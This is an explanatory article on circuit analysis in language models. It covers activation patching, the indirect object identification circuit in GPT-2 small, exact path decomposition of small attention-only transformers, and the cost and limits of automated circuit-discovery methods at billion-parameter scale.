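# Circuit analysis in large language models: why decomposition becomes hard and what a shared benchmark would need to measure

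## Circuits, patching and the standard test case

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. A researcher looks for the few internal parts responsible for it, works out what each contributes, and traces how information passes between them. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. The best-known circuit analysis of a language model, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), covers a very small skill. It explains how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

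### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers) that encodes the token and its position in the text.

That vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers pass information to each other only through it. Each layer's output stays available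 to every later layer unless something cancels it out.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. Each head performs two operations that researchers can study separately. The first determines where to read from by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one. The better the match, the larger the share of attention that position gets. The second determines what to move. It takes a "value" vector from the positions the head attends to, transforms it and writes the result at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and passes its vector through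 a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that gives access to a model's internals, shows both for a near-identical prompt, in which John hands over a bottle of milk instead of a drink. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09, or a probability of 70%, and "John" a logit of 15.35, or just under 5%.

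The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, here 2.74. Most circuit studies of this kind of task use it to measure performance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives for two reasons. First, anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, such as whatever makes the model expect a name. Second, because the residual stream is a sum, each part's direct contribution to the logit difference is close to additive, whereas the same contribution can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can also rise when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

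### Components, edges and circuits

To look for a circuit, a researcher first represents the model as a graph. Each node is a component that the analysis treats as a single unit, most often an attention head or a whole MLP layer. Each edge represents information flowing from one node to another. Because everything passes through the residual stream, almost any component can affect any later one, even many layers away, so the number of edges grows quickly. For GPT-2 small, *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports 158 nodes and 32,491 edges.

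A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. Because this claim is causal, establishing it requires interfering with the components and seeing what changes, not just watching the model run.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The usual way to interfere is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the value it takes on another input. The TransformerLens tutorial does this with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. For a single head and a single pair it goes like this:

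1. Run the model on the original prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and store every head's output. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.34.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input, a paired prompt with a change that alters the right answer: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". Now "John" is correct, and Mary minus John comes to −3.20.
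3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the one stored in step 1. The rest of the model computes as usual from there.
4. Place the new logit difference on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the original behaviour:

effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual)

A head that brings the logit difference from −3.20 up to zero therefore scores just under 0.5. The tutorial repeats the procedure for all 144 heads, averaging over eight prompts, and a handful of heads stand out. Patching the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time, shows roughly where the relevant information is. It stays at the second mention of the name until about layer 7, then moves to the final token. These experiments don't show how the important heads connect to one another.

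The experiment above measures a restoration effect, which is how much of the original behaviour returns when one value from the original run is inserted into the counterfactual run. Inserting one counterfactual value into the original run measures the removal effect instead. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two effects are not symmetric, since a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to restore it.

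The choice of counterfactual prompt matters just as much, because patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above are in English and both call for a name at the end, so the parts of the model that handle those facts score nothing. (Much of the literature calls the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted".)

Ablation removes a component's normal contribution, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the output's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name was present but lost which name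 was repeated. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's value on a paired prompt, as in the removal effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* the argument for this method, which is that the component only takes values it would really produce on some input.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues chose the task of indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, and the model has to finish with "Mary". The sentence is ordinary English, but a short algorithm solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

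The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to attend to "went", and also signal the repetition |
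| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little normally, and help supply the answer when someone ablates the name movers |

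Two parts of the circuit behave in ways the short algorithm would not suggest. The S-inhibition heads transmit the position of the first "John" more than the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching these heads with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the name signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal cut it to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model heavy training penalties for confident wrong answers, but they did not test this.

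### How they found it

They worked backwards from the output by hand, mainly using path patching. This narrower form of activation patching changes one head's output only as a chosen later component receives it, and holds the other heads fixed. It separates a head's direct influence on that component from its influence through other heads.

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, and found three that raise the logit difference and two that lower it. The three helpful heads gave on average 59% of their attention to the indirect object, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. A separate test on the heads' weights supported this, with the copied name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. They then found that the S-inhibition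 heads affect the name movers' queries, that the duplicate token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and that the previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the backup heads by accident. To check for missing copies, it ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The paper kept the eight strongest of these that did not already belong to another group, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary.

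The manual part seems to have been necessary. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the main groups by patching one head at a time and keeping those whose effect stood out statistically. When their counterfactual prompts replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, the method found three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. When the prompts replaced the first two names with random ones instead, it found all the name movers and negative name movers but nothing else. Every head it flagged belonged to the circuit, but no single sweep came close to finding the whole circuit.

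The result has gaps even in GPT-2 small. When every head outside the circuit is ablated, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness, but this test leaves all the MLP layers running. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first does little harm, while ablating all of them after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues explained how the heads move information when the MLPs are intact, and left the MLPs' role in the task for later work.

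### Beyond GPT-2 small

IOI has been the field's standard test case ever since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the study as the example to follow for tracing a circuit by hand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods, covers GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, alongside models of up to 8 billion. IOI remains in use partly because it is convenient. Even small models do the task well, and the paired prompts already exist. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) says that building such pairs from other data takes so much work that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few familiar tasks.

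Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again directly affected the output, but some of them attended to neither name, so the name-mover explanation no longer fitted. Current research models are larger still. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, or 229,376 to 350,208 nodes if each MLP neuron counts separately. Patching each one takes a separate run of the model, and a person still has to interpret the results.

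A result like the IOI circuit is hard to obtain in a larger model, and hard to check once somebody claims to have one. Researchers have responded with a growing number of automated methods, but these are difficult to compare. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers usually compare new methods with older ones ad hoc, using metrics that may not generalise. Seth and colleagues add that the code sits in separate repositories with incompatible formats. If two methods return different circuits for the same behaviour, and nobody knows the true one, it is unclear how to decide which method did better.

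## Why small attention-only models can be decomposed exactly

Researchers can write out the whole computation of a small enough model as a sum of separate pieces using its weights alone, so they don't have to search for circuits by patching. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Their example models typically had 12 attention heads per layer. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers, each with an MLP. How the method works also makes it fairly clear what goes wrong in larger models.

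### From a product to a sum

The simplest case is a model with no layers. It multiplies each token by an embedding matrix, E, to get a vector, then multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, U, to get logits. No information moves between positions, so the model can only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

One attention layer puts 12 heads between these two steps and adds their outputs to the original vector. Writing 1 for the vector itself gives:

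logits = U · (1 + head₁ + head₂ + … + head₁₂) · E · tokens

This is a product with one factor for each stage of the model. Multiplying out the bracket turns it into a sum:

logits = U · E · tokens + U · head₁ · E · tokens + … + U · head₁₂ · E · tokens

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Each of the 13 terms is one path from the input to the logits. The first bypasses the heads, and each of the others goes through one head. The two expressions are equal on every input.

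The expansion also separates each head's two operations. For what the head moves, called the OV part (output-value), multiplying its matrices by E and U gives one large table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary: how far attending to the first token raises or lowers the logit of the second. For where the head reads from, called the QK part (query-key), there is another table of the same size, whose entries score each pairing of a current token with an earlier one. A function called softmax converts the scores at each position into shares of attention that add up to 1. (Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, although each belongs to a single head.)

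Every head still contains a nonlinear step, the softmax. To separate it out, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. The first run records each head's attention pattern, meaning how much every position attends to every other. The second run uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity is in computing the patterns, and in a one-layer model the QK table gives the scores that the softmax turns into patterns directly from the tokens.

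One complication is that these models, like most transformers, rescale the stream each time a layer reads from it, an operation called layer normalisation. Most of this operation folds into the neighbouring weights, but the amount of rescaling depends on the input, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on each path. The sum still holds, but paths through different layers become hard to compare.

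### Reading a one-layer model

Together the two tables describe patterns made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, because any amount of text can separate the first token from the other two. They found skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in the tables. Some explain odd mistakes that the model makes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and nothing links all three tokens.

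Most of the heads mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues tested for this using eigenvalues, which avoided reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue corresponds roughly to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads the positive ones clearly dominated. The test isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits, but inspecting the tables directly gave the same result.

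Whether this amounts to understanding the model depends on the standard. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know what a query does, and no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already produces the same effect.

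A smaller vocabulary makes the tables readable. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a simplified IOI task with six names, two marker tokens and a fixed word order. A one-layer model with one head split its probability evenly between the two names in each sequence, but with two heads it solved all 60 possible sequences. The first head's output lies mostly along the sum of the two names' directions (correct plus wrong), and the second head's lies mostly along their difference (correct minus wrong), so adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name.

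Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models, such as the 26-head one in GPT-2 small, may be more complicated than a task requires because the same parts have to serve many tasks. This is plausible, but the comparison with the tiny model is loose, because the tiny model was trained on all 60 sequences in every batch and never had to process ordinary English.

### Two layers and the induction head

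A second layer of heads reads a stream that already contains the first layer's output. A first-layer head can therefore affect a second-layer head in three ways:

- **Q-composition** changes the later head's query, and so what it looks for.
- **K-composition** changes its keys, and so which positions match.
- **V-composition** changes its values, and so what it moves once it attends somewhere.

All three occur among the links that Wang and colleagues traced in the IOI circuit.

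Only V-composition adds paths to the expansion of the logits. If one head moves information from position A to position B and a later head moves it on to C, the pair acts like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns, so they appear in a separate expansion of the attention scores. Each second-layer query and key is a sum of 13 terms, so each attention score in a second-layer head is a sum of 169 terms.

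The two-layer model used composition mainly to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and after "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs" the model should predict "ley".

1. At "ley", a previous token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes into the stream that the token before was "urs".
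2. At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "urs".
3. The induction head's keys include what the previous token head wrote. The key at "ley" therefore matches the query, and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV part copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

Step 3, K-composition, is why the standard mechanism needs two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "ley" depends only on "ley" and its position, so it can't carry the information that "urs" came before. If the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect on the output.

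### How well the account holds up

Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism in several ways. An induction head must match identical tokens in its QK part and copy them in its OV part, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of every induction head in the model. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which token follows which are useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence.

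They also had to justify ignoring the virtual attention heads, which might matter in aggregate even if each is weak. No single activation corresponds to a virtual head, so nobody can ablate one directly. Their algorithm removes whole classes of path instead:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The resulting loss (the model's prediction error) reflects the direct path alone.
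3. Run it again in the same way, but have each head add the output saved in the previous run. This brings in the paths through one head. Another repeat brings in the paths through two.

The drop in loss at each repeat measures what the newly added paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little in this model, so Elhage and colleagues concentrated on the direct path and the individual heads. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the result covers only V-composition, so the induction head counts as a path through one head even though it depends on two layers.

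Their account needed a correction to its diagram of how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. The original diagram showed only K-composition, and only with one previous token head, because a bug in their matrix library made the calculation measure something narrower that happened to pick out this kind of link. The corrected diagram keeps the link but shows more composition. In particular, two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

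Later tests found that the four-step story leaves out a good deal. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested it on a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer. The researchers fed the induction heads information from unrelated text along every route that should be irrelevant under the story. If the story were complete, the model would have predicted just as well as before. Instead, it kept only 35% of the benefit it normally gets from its induction heads. Replacing the irrelevant inputs to the values alone left 90%, to the keys alone 79%, and to the queries alone 51%. Some people who had written about induction heads guessed the result roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

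The researchers closed most of the gap by allowing for other first-layer heads and a window of three tokens instead of one. A fairly specific version of the revised explanation recovered 86%, and a vaguer one recovered 91%. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues ran a similar analysis on what appears to be the same model, with a stricter measure that covered ordinary text in general. Their first version explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, and their last explained 73.5%. Part of what was missing was that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of tokens that have appeared earlier, whether or not the current context matches, which they call parroting.

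The expansion is exact, but a short explanation drawn from it may not be, because it keeps only a few of the terms. Even with every term available, researchers have to find the ones that matter by running the kind of experiments they need from the start with larger models.

### How the number of paths grows

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same decomposition into paths for a different purpose, and a way to count the paths. With attention patterns held fixed, at each layer a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer. That gives 1 + H options per layer, and (1 + H)^L paths in a model with L layers. The number that pass through exactly k heads is H^k times the number of ways to choose k layers out of L.

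| Model shape | Paths through at most one head | Paths through exactly two heads | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 12 heads | 25 | 144 | 169 |
| 12 layers of 12 heads | 145 | 9,504 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 32 layers of 32 heads | 1,025 | 507,904 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸ |

The middle row is GPT-2 small with its MLP layers removed. The last row is a model close in size to the larger ones Li and Subramani studied.

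There is some evidence that long paths do very little, which would make these totals matter less. Dong and colleagues trained small models, with six layers of two or three heads, to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The step-by-step ablation also helps because it measures all paths of a given length together and needs only one more run for each extra head in the path.

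Neither result shows that a deep model is simple. The tasks were small and artificial, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual attention heads to matter more in larger models. The count also leaves out everything that determines the attention patterns, and in a deep model, a late head's pattern can depend on all the layers before it.

### What MLP layers change

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could apply to less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

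An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies an activation function to each number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Both multiplications expand into paths as before, but the activation function between them does not. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one path contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −5. The neuron receives −2 and outputs 0. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results would give 3. Each path's contribution to the output therefore depends on all the other paths that reach the same neuron, so no sum of separate terms reproduces the output.

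One could apply the method that worked for attention to an MLP layer by recording which neurons are on for a given input and holding that record fixed, which makes the layer linear. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, objects that this is circular because the only general way to get the record is to run the layer, so the nonlinear step still needs explaining. But fixing the attention patterns also leaves a nonlinear step to be explained later, and that approach was productive. The difference could lie in the MLP layer itself, or just in the number of nonlinear steps.

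Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that a single attention head can do the work of an MLP neuron, which helps to separate the two possibilities. Their construction uses the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number x by σ(x), a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At each position, the head can attend only to the current token and to one extra token that never changes. They set the attention scores so that softmax gives the current token a weight of exactly σ(x). The head reads the value x from the current token and 0 from the extra one, so its output is x · σ(x), the same as the neuron's. The match is exact for SiLU and very close for ReLU and for GeLU, which GPT-2 uses.

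An attention-only model can therefore do anything that a model with MLP layers of this kind can do, and path expansion applies to it, so having no MLP layers can't be what makes a model easy to decompose. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and the conversion would add 49,152 more. Huben and Morris point out that GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers but would need about 500 times as many heads, and they name scale as the main obstacle to using their result.

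Converting each of GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons per layer into an attention head would raise the number of paths through one layer from 13 to 13 × 3,073 = 39,949, and through all twelve layers from 2.3 × 10¹³ to about 1.7 × 10⁵⁵. Elhage and colleagues had at most 24 attention patterns to make sense of in a 12-head model, so the small number of nonlinear steps was probably the main reason their analysis was manageable, though perhaps not the only one. The conversion also doesn't make a neuron's role clearer, since the new head's attention pattern only shows how active the neuron is, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

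Changing the architecture removes the algebraic problem more directly. Sharkey studied bilinear MLP layers, which have no activation function. Each layer multiplies the stream by two different matrices, then multiplies the two results number by number. The layer is still nonlinear, but its product of two sums expands into a sum of products. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, the output becomes 13 ordinary paths plus 169 pairs of paths that meet in the MLP layer. In earlier experiments at about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers performed at least as well as standard ones with ReLU or GeLU, though Sharkey knew of no tests at larger scales.

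*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also replaces softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns. This makes the whole transformer a polynomial in its input, and it reportedly performs about as well as a standard one on language tasks. Each attention layer multiplies the polynomial's degree by 5 and each bilinear MLP layer doubles it, so twelve layers of both give degree 10¹². Every term has an exact formula, but for deep networks the full table of coefficients can be too large to write out, so the analysis has to use the smaller tables for individual layers.

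## Searching billion-parameter models for circuits

A model with billions of parameters has too many paths for anyone to read them all, so researchers search for circuits by experiment. They choose a task, a set of prompt pairs and a measure of performance such as the logit difference. They then choose which candidate components or connections to test, usually attention heads, MLP neurons or the edges between components. Some search methods return a finished circuit, while others score each candidate and the researcher keeps as many of the top candidates as the behaviour seems to need.

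### Patching every candidate

The most direct method patches each candidate in turn and measures its exact removal effect, the change in output when only that candidate takes its counterfactual value. Each measurement takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), so the total number of passes is the number of candidates times the number of prompt pairs. The table gives the totals for 100 prompt pairs on GPT-2 small and on Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

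| Candidates | Number in GPT-2 small | Forward passes | Number in Llama-3.1 8B | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 14,400 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 3.7 million | 458,752 | 46 million |
| Edges | 32,491 | 3.2 million | 1,592,881 | 159 million |

The edges here connect heads, MLP layers, the input and the output, with a head's query, key and value counted as separate inputs.

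In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) timed the head-level search on Llama-3.1 8B and found that it took 97 minutes on the slowest of their five tasks. At the same speed per pass, searching the neurons would take about 30 days and searching the edges about 105. Their method, which learns a ranking by patching whole sets of heads, took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task. On GPT-2 small and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, exact patching takes seconds to minutes, and their method was two to eight times slower.

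Llama-3.1 8B has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only seven times as many heads, so exact patching of heads is still practical at 8 billion parameters. It takes too much compute mainly when researchers want to search at a finer level than individual heads.

### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), takes a graph of the model, a set of prompt pairs and a threshold, and returns a circuit. It works backwards from the output:

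1. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than the threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
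4. Repeat for every edge into that component, then move on to the next component towards the input.

ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so each step runs the remaining circuit as a whole, unlike methods that score candidates separately. It is also greedy, because it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which it tried the edges changed the result.

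*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge. For Llama-3.1 8B that would be about 1.6 million passes per prompt, and they can't all run in parallel, because each decision to keep or remove an edge depends on the ones before it.

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The edges covered all five component types in the circuit those researchers had identified.

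ACDC did less well on other tasks. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers, which are heads that lower the right answer's logit, when it used the logit difference as its measure, because removing them looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual replacement values but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Researchers couldn't check these settings the same way in a large model, because nobody knows the right circuit.

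### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate passes by estimating each removal effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation, measured on the original prompt. (An activation is usually a vector, so the multiplication is a dot product.) A single backward pass, which also computes gradients in training, gives this rate for every activation in the model. Each prompt pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many candidates there are.

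*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. Each edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. On average over the paper's tasks, these scores recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods. For 100 prompt pairs on Llama-3.1 8B, scoring every edge this way would take 200 forward and 100 backward passes, while patching each edge separately would take 159 million forward passes.

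Attribution patching treats the model's response as linear, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose the share of attention that a head gives to a name is σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. If x is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the counterfactual prompt, the share falls from 99.75% to 0.25%, a drop of 99.5 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) lists this problem, called saturation, as a weakness of gradient-based methods, along with sensitivity to layer normalisation.

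Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the example, five evenly spaced points from −3.6 to 6 give an average slope of 0.082 and an estimated change of 0.98. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, Hanna and colleagues combined this method with edge attribution patching to get more faithful circuits. The combination, called EAP-IG, takes m forward and backward passes per prompt pair for m points, plus the runs that record the two sets of activations.

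EAP-IG usually moves between the two prompts by blending their input vectors, which changes every component, whereas exact patching changes only one. Averaging over more points therefore gives a more precise result, but not necessarily one closer to the exact removal effect. Relevance patching instead keeps the simple formula but replaces the usual rules for computing gradients through certain transformer operations with hand-designed ones (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*).

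The extra passes don't always help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by several methods on 15 model-task combinations, then ablated the top-ranked heads and measured how much of the behaviour disappeared. A score of 1 means that as much disappeared as when they ablated every head. Averaged over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits, exact patching scored 0.64, edge attribution patching 0.56 and EAP-IG 0.51.

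Those rankings put the heads with the largest positive effects first. Ranking by size regardless of sign lowered the scores to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.44, presumably because it promotes heads that work against the right answer. Whether a circuit should include such heads depends on what the circuit is for, since they are part of how the model computes its output, but ablating them improves its answers.

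### Learning which parts to keep

All the scoring methods so far assess candidates separately and can miss effects that appear only when several candidates change together. Mask learning changes many at once. It gives each candidate an adjustable number α between 0 and 1, and replaces the candidate's activation with a blend:

α × (current activation) + (1 − α) × (counterfactual activation)

Gradient descent then adjusts the α values while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards preserving the behaviour and penalises keeping candidates. Rounding each α to 0 or 1 at the end gives a circuit.

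Arora and colleagues report that methods using such a penalty need a lot of tuning and can be unstable. Each penalty strength also gives only one circuit size, so researchers have to train again for each size they want to compare.

A recent example is *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which also learns whether each component mainly transforms information or passes it on. One test was predicting the last letter of an acronym, such as the "A" in "TLA" for "The Three Letter Acronym". Ablating the circuit it found in GPT-2 cut accuracy on this task by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the next best method, activation patching. The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, and even so, some of the reported results come from one run instead of three because of a 48-hour limit.

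Matryoshka Attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues introduce, drops the penalty and learns a ranking. Every candidate starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. Choose a circuit size k at random, from one candidate to all but one.
2. Add the same constant to every score and pass the results through σ, choosing the constant so that the α values add up to k.
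3. Run the model with each candidate blended according to its α.
4. Adjust the scores to bring the output closer to the original behaviour.

For example, suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their α values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with k = 2. A candidate's α can only go up as k increases, so a single ranking gives a circuit of every size, each containing all the smaller ones. The older mask-learning methods needed about 50 times as much computation to produce a similar range of sizes.

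Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores match those of a form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects the scores using runs that change many candidates together. For fine-grained searches, including one over Llama's individual neurons, they used 5,000 training steps. The method ranks first at the edge level on the field's shared benchmark.

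Their comparison of rankings also helps locate the errors in gradient-based scores. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did but ranked MLP layers very differently. Exact patching agreed with Matryoshka Attribution more closely than those methods did on both heads and MLP layers. Studies that search only over heads, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments do, may therefore make gradient-based approximations look more accurate than they are.

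A learned ranking also depends on its training objective. Matryoshka Attribution is trained to find parts that preserve the behaviour when everything else takes its counterfactual value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead tested it by removing the top-ranked heads from an otherwise intact model, and it scored 0.55, well below exact patching.

### How hard the search is in principle

A faster method can reduce the compute needed to score candidates, but choosing the best set of them is a harder problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks built entirely from layers of neurons. In a typical version, the task is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that produces the network's output on one given input without the other neurons.

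They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, here the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class that is probably harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit is allowed to be a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete.

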